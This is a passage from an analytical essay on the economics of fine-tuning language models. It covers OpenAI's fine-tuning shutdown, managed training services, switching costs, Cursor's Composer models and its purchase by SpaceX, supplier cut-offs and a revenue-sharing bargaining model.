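| 6 January 2027 | Nobody can start a new training job |
| 14 January 2027 | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini stop working, and tuned versions with them |

In October, OpenAI announced the January shutdown, giving three months' notice although its stated minimum for generally available models is six. The two GPT-4.1 models are the only ones on its price list that customers can still tune, so a model trained on the final permitted day will run for eight days.

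A company that fine-tuned GPT-4.1 can't move the model elsewhere, because OpenAI never released the weights. If the company kept its training data, that data may work well on another base model. One customer asked in the OpenAI forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* whether the money spent on tuning would be wasted. Most of it will be wasted for companies that can't reuse their data.

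Microsoft, which hosts the same models, gives its customers longer. It plans to run tuned GPT-4o models until 31 March 2027 and tuned GPT-4.1 models for a year after training ends. It invited OpenAI's customers to bring their training data and retrain there, but those who wanted GPT-4o had to join by 31 March 2026, five weeks before OpenAI announced the closure.

OpenAI said newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better, and that fewer customers needed tuning. *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes a company email saying that "prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster." OpenAI's prices support the claim about cost. A tuned GPT-4.1 costs $3 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens, which is 30 times Luna's input price and 24 times its output price. A company that tuned GPT-4.1 to produce a particular format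 should probably switch to a newer model.

OpenAI's explanation applies less well to companies that tuned a model on private judgement, because a model that follows instructions better doesn't help when nobody can write the instructions. OpenAI may also have had reasons it did not give, and one forum user suspected that it was short of GPUs. Sawers reports that Google and Amazon still offered managed tuning of Gemini and Claude in May, so not every supplier had concluded that customers no longer need it. Those customers run the same risk, though, because Google and Anthropic also decide when to retire their models.

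### Owned weights and managed services

A company can avoid this risk without running its own training machines by using a managed service, but it needs to check whether it can export the finished model.

Tinker, the Thinking Machines service that Bridgewater used, trains open-weight models and charges by the token. According to Sacra's *Thinking Machines*, customers can download their saved checkpoints, so they could run their models elsewhere if Tinker closed. Huynh estimates that, for small models, Tinker costs two to four times as much as renting GPUs directly. That estimate may be high because Huynh's company sells GPU time, but the difference hardly matters when a training run costs a few hundred dollars.

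Amazon's Nova Forge gives customers a partly trained model and lets them continue training it on a mix of their own data and Amazon's. Amazon argues that tuning an open-weight model without its original training data risks making it forget what it had learned. Forge also makes customers more dependent on Amazon. WorkOS reports that AWS, Amazon's cloud business, does not provide the raw weights and that Forge models run only on its Bedrock service. Info-Tech Research Group found no way to export them in the AWS documentation. The service costs $100,000 a year, according to SiliconANGLE's *AWS introduces Nova Forge for training bespoke 'Novella' frontier models* (2025).

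| Option | Can the company take the model away? | Who decides when it stops running? |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights on its own or rented machines | Yes | The company |
| Tinker | Yes, by downloading a checkpoint | The company, once it has the checkpoint |
| Nova Forge | No | Amazon |
| OpenAI's fine-tuning | No | OpenAI |

The Forge subscription would add $8,300 a month to the insurer's upkeep and only about a month to its payback period. The bigger objection is dependence, because a company that trained its own model to escape one supplier's decisions would then be subject to another's.

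### An advantage, or a lower price for everyone?

Intercom's rivals can download the same Qwen model and train it on their own customers' conversations. Intercom's post explains the method, including the mistake of training only on clear cases. Much of the labelling came free from the GPT system that Intercom already ran. Once several companies have made the same saving, one is likely to lower its prices to win customers and the others will have to follow, so most of the saving goes to customers.

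Until then the first company keeps it. Fin's price per resolved issue doesn't depend on its running costs, so a cheaper summariser is extra profit for as long as no rival forces the price down. The value of a head start is roughly

value = months ahead × monthly net saving − build cost

With the insurer's original figures, a year's head start is worth $420,000 and a five-month head start is worth nothing. A project that saves money immediately and pays for itself within a couple of months, as Intercom's probably did, is worthwhile even if everybody copies it. A project that takes a year to build and another year to pay back is much riskier, because rivals and API suppliers have two years to catch up.

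Size can make the saving last longer. A rival with 1 million documents a month can't cover $30,000 of upkeep, so it can't match the lower costs of a company with 10 million by copying its method. But the rival can rent a cheap model, which limits the larger company's advantage to the difference between its own cost and the rival's API bill, and at Luna's prices there may be no difference.

The cost advantage is strongest when private data make a small model good enough for a job that no cheap API model can do. A rival without the data must then pay flagship prices or accept worse answers. In the insurer's case, a rival that needed GPT-6.2 Astra would pay $280,000 a month for work that costs the insurer $40,000, including upkeep. The insurer would keep this advantage even if rivals downloaded the same base model, but would lose it if a version of Luna could do the job from a prompt.

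## Do distribution and workflow integration protect a product better than its model does?

A company can keep its customers even when rivals' models are just as good and cheap. They may stay because the product already connects to their files, because their staff know how to use it, or because nobody has shown them anything else. Economists studied this kind of protection long before language models, in industries where competitors could easily copy an invention.

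### EMI's scanner

The British company EMI brought the CAT scanner to the United States in 1973. Its engineer Godfrey Hounsfield shared a Nobel Prize for the invention, but EMI lost its market lead within six years and had left the business by the eighth year. Hospitals needed far more training and servicing for the scanner than for their other equipment, and EMI could not provide it. General Electric and Technicare, which could, took the scanner apart, copied its main features and sold their own versions to hospitals that already trusted them.

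Teece (1986), in *Profiting From Technological Innovation*, used cases like this to argue that when an invention is easy to copy, the profit may go to whoever owns its complementary assets. These are the other things a company needs to sell the invention, such as sales channels, service staff and linked products. Pacemakers were also easy to imitate, and the companies with the best access to specialised marketing did well.

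Teece's *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation* calls an asset generic if it needs no tailoring to the invention, like a factory that can make almost any running shoe. An inventor can safely rent a generic asset because other suppliers exist. Specialised assets are tied to the invention. For example, Mazda's rotary engine needed its own repair shops, which had little use without the engine. The owner of a specialised asset can demand most of the profit, or learn the technology and become a competitor.

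Teece adds that complementary assets matter little while companies are still trying very different designs, and become decisive after one design has won and competition shifts to price and volume. People applying the theory often leave out this condition. A company that builds a sales and service operation around the wrong design can lose the investment.

### Applying the theory to language models

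A fine-tuned model is usually easy to copy, apart from any private judgement or records used to train it. Under Teece's theory, most of the profit from such a model should therefore go to companies that control complementary assets, such as distribution.

Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj applied the theory to generative AI in *Old Moats for New Models* (2024). They focused mainly on the makers of large models and listed six complementary assets that favour the biggest: computing power, systems for serving users, safety procedures, benchmarks, private training data, and feedback from many users. They predicted that a few companies would control the models and that start-ups would be confined to the "application layer", the products that customers use. The model owners could then set the fees start-ups pay and control their access to the models.

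Azoulay and colleagues expected control of complementary assets to keep the market concentrated. They did not expect patents or secrecy to keep new competitors out for long, and the best open-weight model is now only about three months behind the frontier. They also thought one "rogue" giant might give its models away. They had Meta in mind, but Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Alibaba now do this instead.

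Open weights have not brought their makers much money, which fits the theory. Tech Policy Press, citing Mozilla's report on open-source AI, puts open models at about a third of the world's AI work and about 4% of the revenue. That means they earn roughly a twelfth as much as closed models per unit of work. The figures don't show how much companies earn from products built on open models, so we can't tell from them whether the profit has moved to the application layer or gone to customers as lower prices.

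Complementary assets can last a long time. Azoulay and colleagues point out that Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk still dominate the market for synthetic insulin more than two decades after their formulation patents expired, helped by their brands and distribution. But products built on language models change faster than insulin does.

### What it costs a law firm to leave

Workflow integration is a loose term for several separate obstacles to switching. Suppose a firm of 300 lawyers uses an AI product to review contracts and is considering switching to a rival's.

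The current product can already search the firm's document system, and a replacement would need its own connection. Copying the permissions is harder, because law firms bar some lawyers from seeing certain clients' files, and a mistake could expose one client's documents to a lawyer acting for its opponent. The current product also holds an audit trail of who saw which document and which AI answer they relied on. The firm may need that record years later in a dispute, so it must export it or keep paying for access.

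Lawyers' habits are probably the biggest obstacle to switching, since each lawyer has to learn where the new product is reliable and where it needs checking. The firm must also negotiate with the supplier, and perhaps with its own insurer and clients, over who is liable if the product misses a clause. If the old contract has a year left to run, the firm pays for both products for that year.

None of these costs depends on which model is inside the product. A rough calculation shows how they compare with a better model:

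months to recover the cost of switching = cost of switching ÷ monthly gain from the better product

A firm with 300 lawyers might spend $150,000 reconnecting records and permissions to a new product, and $100,000 on reviews and contracts. If each lawyer also spends ten hours learning the product, at $200 an hour, that adds $600,000, for a total of $850,000. A rival product that saves every lawyer ten hours a year is worth $600,000 annually, so the firm recovers the cost of switching in 17 months. If it saves only two hours a year, that takes just over seven years. A model that scores a few points higher will rarely be enough to make the firm switch, but a product that does a new kind of work might.

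These costs don't all protect the AI supplier. The firm owns its documents, and any competent software company can build a connection to the system that holds them, so in Teece's terms the connection is close to generic. A supplier that owns the records, as Thomson Reuters does with Westlaw, is much better protected. Permissions and habits are more closely tied to a particular product.

### Do customers actually stay?

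There is little good data on how many customers leave these products. In web search, Allcott and colleagues estimated that a better Bing would win almost no users from Google. Search is free and switching engines takes seconds, which suggests that habit and defaults alone can keep users. But a business with a purchasing department compares products more deliberately than a person searching the web.

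Legal software offers an indirect test. Legora, a Swedish company that competes with Harvey for law firms, reportedly grew on off-the-shelf models. If so, a legal product can win customers without its own model. Harvey's growth also suggests this, because it sold mostly rented models for about a year before it went back to training. But many law firms are buying their first AI product, and winning a first purchase is easier than keeping a customer that several competitors are also pursuing. Growth figures don't separate first purchases from customers kept against competitors, so Legora is better evidence about distribution than about switching costs.

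Thomson Reuters also relies on third-party models for most of CoCounsel's work, even though it has trained its own. Intercom's agent Fin got most of its improvement from the parts around its main model. Each of these companies could change its product's model without asking customers to change anything.

### Cursor trains its own model

Cursor, a code editor in which AI models write and change software, has both a large user base and a tuned model, so it shows what each contributes. For years it relied on models rented from OpenAI and Anthropic. By March 2026 it had more than a million daily users and about 50,000 business customers, according to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model on top of Chinese open-source* (2026). By then its suppliers were also its competitors, with Anthropic selling the coding agent Claude Code and OpenAI selling Codex.

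That month Cursor released Composer 2, a model that only does programming. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company started from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them for each token, and continued its pretraining on mostly code. To test whether this extra pretraining helped, Cursor gave a smaller Qwen model three different amounts of it, followed by identical reinforcement learning. The versions that predicted Cursor's private code better also scored better after reinforcement learning.

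Cursor ran the reinforcement learning in its own harness, with the same tools the finished model would have, on tasks chosen to match what developers commonly ask for. The reward covered style and communication as well as correct code, and penalised faults such as making a to-do list and leaving it unfinished. It also penalised long answers, most sharply on easy tasks, where users notice the delay. Much of this depends on knowing how people use the product, which a rival with the same base model but no users would have to guess.

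CursorBench, Cursor's own test, uses real requests from the company's engineers. The typical request is 390 characters long and leads to 181 changed lines. Two widely used public tests have much longer instructions, but their typical change is 7 to 10 lines.

| Model | CursorBench | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Price per million tokens, input / output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 1.5 | 44.2 | 47.9 | |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 61.7 | $0.50 / $2.50 |
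| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2 | 58.0 | $5 / $25 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 75.1 | $2.50 / $15 |

Terminal-Bench scores depend on the harness as well as the model, and Anthropic has published a higher score for Opus, 65.4, with optimised settings. Composer 2 was roughly level with Opus and behind GPT-5.4, at a tenth of Opus's price. Cursor's engineers wrote the requests in CursorBench, and Composer 2 was trained to please users like them, so Terminal-Bench, as an outside test, is the safer guide.

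Cursor did not mention Kimi when it launched the model. Moonshot staff identified the base, and within two days Cursor co-founder Aman Sanger conceded that it was "a miss to not mention the Kimi base". The omission embarrassed Cursor, but its use of a base that anybody could download also shows how little the company's position depended on the weights.

Composer 2.5 kept the same base model but trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks. During reinforcement learning, it received written hints when it made a mistake, such as calling the wrong tool. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports results from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, whose index of coding agents scored Claude Code with Opus 4.7 at 67, Codex with GPT-5.5 at 65, and Cursor with Composer 2.5 at 63. Composer 2.5 cost $0.44 per task in its fast mode, compared with $4.14 for Opus 4.7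 at maximum effort.

Cursor therefore trailed slightly, at roughly a ninth of Opus's cost. On the same index, however, Composer 2.5 beat Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 when those models ran inside Cursor's harness. Each model, including Cursor's tuned one, did best in its own company's software. A company that rents a model may therefore get less out of it than the supplier does, and training a model in its own harness is one way to make up the difference.

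The cheaper model helped Cursor with a serious cost problem. Cursor was losing money on individual subscribers and relied on its business contracts. The Decoder reports Cursor's estimate that a $200 monthly subscription to Claude Code can use about $5,000 of computing. If that is right, Anthropic can give its heaviest users 25 times as much computing as they pay for, while Cursor pays full price for the same model.

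### SpaceX buys the users

In April 2026 SpaceX, which by then included Elon Musk's AI company xAI, obtained the right to buy Cursor for $60 billion. It agreed in June to make the purchase in shares, and Cursor (2026) announced on 14 August that the deal was complete. Fortune (2026) says the deal is meant to give SpaceX a coding agent that competes with those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google. In April the investor Tunguz put Cursor's revenue at $2 billion a year, so the price was about 30 times revenue. He explained the deal as combining Cursor's distribution with xAI's computing power.

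SpaceX's deal for Cursor looks much like EMI's story seen from the other side. SpaceX already had models but lacked developers who used them. Since Composer was built on a free base model, SpaceX was presumably paying mostly for the users, the harness and the people who had built them. However, the price may reflect the jump in SpaceX's shares after its stock-market debut as much as Cursor's value.

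The sale also weakens the case that distribution is enough. Cursor had a million daily users, yet it still joined a company that could supply computing on the scale its competitors had. Cursor said in its announcement that access to SpaceX's chips would let it build stronger and cheaper models.

### What a supplier can do

Teece warned that a partner who controls something essential may turn into a competitor. An AI supplier can sell to its customer's customers, change prices, or cut off access. Anthropic has sold to its customers' customers in both law and programming. In early February 2026, shares in Thomson Reuters and in RELX, which owns LexisNexis, fell by more than a tenth in a day after Anthropic released its legal plug-in. The falls reflected investors' fears, but they aren't evidence that any law firm cancelled a contract. Thomson Reuters went on using Claude in CoCounsel.

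A model supplier's bluntest option is to cut off access. Two weeks after SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor, OpenAI told SpaceX that it would stop supplying Cursor and proposed a shutoff date of 12 November. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service, citing earlier breaches by Musk's companies. Its contract let it cancel within a limited time after a change of ownership. OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract provided, 76 days, but withheld its next model, Astra, from Cursor.

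European law would not have helped Cursor. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*, notes that the EU's rules on switching cloud providers protect customers who choose to switch, but not those whose provider stops supplying them.

OpenAI may have had another reason to withdraw from Cursor, beyond its old quarrel with Musk. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) points out that Cursor generates many OpenAI outputs on real programming work, which would make good training data for SpaceX's Grok models. Musk had admitted under oath that xAI broke OpenAI's terms, though nobody has accused Cursor of misusing outputs. Still, a large product is a greater distillation risk to its supplier than a small one, so distribution can make a company more likely to lose access to the supplier's models.

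Anthropic acted similarly in 2025, when it restricted the coding tool Windsurf's access to Claude as OpenAI moved to buy the company. It has kept supplying Cursor, and IDC suggests that Anthropic may value its access to SpaceX's computing power more than it fears the competition.

Both cut-offs came after a rival of the supplier bought the customer or planned to, so they are weak evidence that a supplier would drop an independent customer that pays its bills. But the risk is direct for a company hoping to sell itself to a large technology firm, because its users may lose some of the models they came for.

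On 3 September, IDC expected the withdrawal to weaken Cursor and strengthen Codex, but saw no decisive leader among the coding products. Developers could still use OpenAI's models in Cursor with their own API keys, although they would lose Cursor's billing and automatic choice of model. IDC also reported that Grok 4.6 had gained meaningful adoption in Cursor within weeks of its release, but gave no numbers. This is still useful evidence about switching, because the developers changed models without changing editors.

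### How a fallback model changes the split

A tuned model can also help a company that never uses it for most of its work, by giving it somewhere to go if the supplier asks for too much. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Games*, study the negotiation between the maker of a general model and a company that adapts it for one field. The two agree how to share the revenue. The maker then decides how good a model to build, and the company decides how much to improve it. In equations:

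maker's profit = s × revenue − cost of building

company's profit = (1 − s) × revenue − cost of adapting

where s is the maker's share. Each side's effort depends on the split. If the maker gets too little, it builds a poor model, and if the company gets too little, it stops improving it. Laufer and colleagues find that a company will contribute improvements, free-ride by using the model as it is, or stay out of the market.

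In an invented example, a product of quality x earns $100 million × x. Building a model of quality q costs its maker $100 million × q². Raising that quality by g costs the company selling the product $400 million × g², because the company is worse at this work. If the maker receives a share s of the revenue and the company keeps the rest, the maker's best choice is q = s ÷ 2 and the company's is g = (1 − s) ÷ 8.

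| Maker's share | Quality of the general model | Revenue | Maker's profit | Company's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.10 | $20.0m | $3.0m | $12.0m |
| 43% | 0.21 | $28.6m | $7.7m | $14.3m |
| 51% | 0.26 | $31.6m | $9.6m | $14.0m |
| 69% | 0.35 | $38.4m | $14.6m | $11.3m |
| 100% | 0.50 | $50.0m | $25.0m | $0 |

The company does best by giving the model's maker 43% of its revenue, because the maker would build a worse model for a smaller share. The maker would prefer to take all the revenue. Nash bargaining, a standard rule for predicting the result, picks the split that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over having no deal. If neither side can earn anything without the other, the maker gets about 69%.

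Now suppose the company can download a free model of quality 0.05, about a seventh as good as the one the maker would build for a 69% share of revenue. By adapting the free model and keeping all the revenue, the company would earn $11.25 million, almost the same as under the 69% deal. It therefore has little reason to accept that deal, and the maker's predicted share falls to 51%. The company still uses the maker's model but ends up $2.7 million better off.

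Real suppliers mostly charge a list price rather than a share of revenue, and a company can make several of them compete for its business. The example does help explain why Cursor trained Composer while it still sold Claude and GPT. A tuned model that is a few points behind can help a company negotiate better terms, and it keeps the product working if a supplier leaves. It doesn't stop the supplier from selling its own subsidised product, which was Cursor's other problem.

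A tuned model is worth most as a fallback to a company that already has customers. A company without customers has no revenue to share, and a supplier has little reason to negotiate with it. For an established product, distribution protects against rival software companies because switching costs make its customers harder to win over, while a tuned model limits how much of its revenue a model supplier can take.

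### Agents that can use any software

The strongest objection to relying on workflow integration is that AI may be removing the barriers to switching products. An agent that can open any program, read its screens and move data between systems has less need for built-in connections, and a user who asks for work in plain English has fewer menus to learn. The Decoder raises the possibility that Cursor's users might skip the editor and work with an agent from the model's supplier.

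For the law firm in the earlier example, capable agents might reduce the costs as follows.

| Cost of switching | Now | With capable agents |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnecting records and permissions | $150,000 | $30,000 |
| Security review, liability and contract | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Lawyers' time to learn the product | $600,000 | $120,000 |
| Total | $850,000 | $250,000 |

A firm that switches to the rival would now break even in 5 months instead of 17 if the rival saves ten hours a lawyer, and in about two years instead of seven if it saves two. Both estimates depend mostly on the assumption that learning time falls by four-fifths, which is a guess. Lawyers who have to check every citation may take nearly as long to learn when to trust a new agent as they took to learn the old software.

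An agent that can read every system in a firm can also leak data from all of them, so the firm will want tighter permissions and better records of who did what. The company that manages those controls becomes harder for the customer to replace, and it may well be the owner of the document system or the agent's supplier rather than the maker of the specialist product between them.

Teece's point about timing also supports the objection. In a few years, coding products have moved from completing a line, to editing files on request, to agents that work alone for long periods. Cursor now describes its business as building "AI teammates". If the design is still changing this fast, an editor with a million users may turn out to be an asset suited to an earlier design. Azoulay and colleagues accept that new techniques can reduce the value of any complementary asset, including those on their own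 list.

Programming is probably where switching is easiest. A developer's code sits in ordinary files that any tool can open, so the same person can use Claude Code and Cursor on the same day. A new product has a much harder time getting access to a law firm's client files or a hospital's patient records. Products in those fields are therefore probably in less danger than Cursor's difficulties suggest, unless customers trust the model's supplier with their records.
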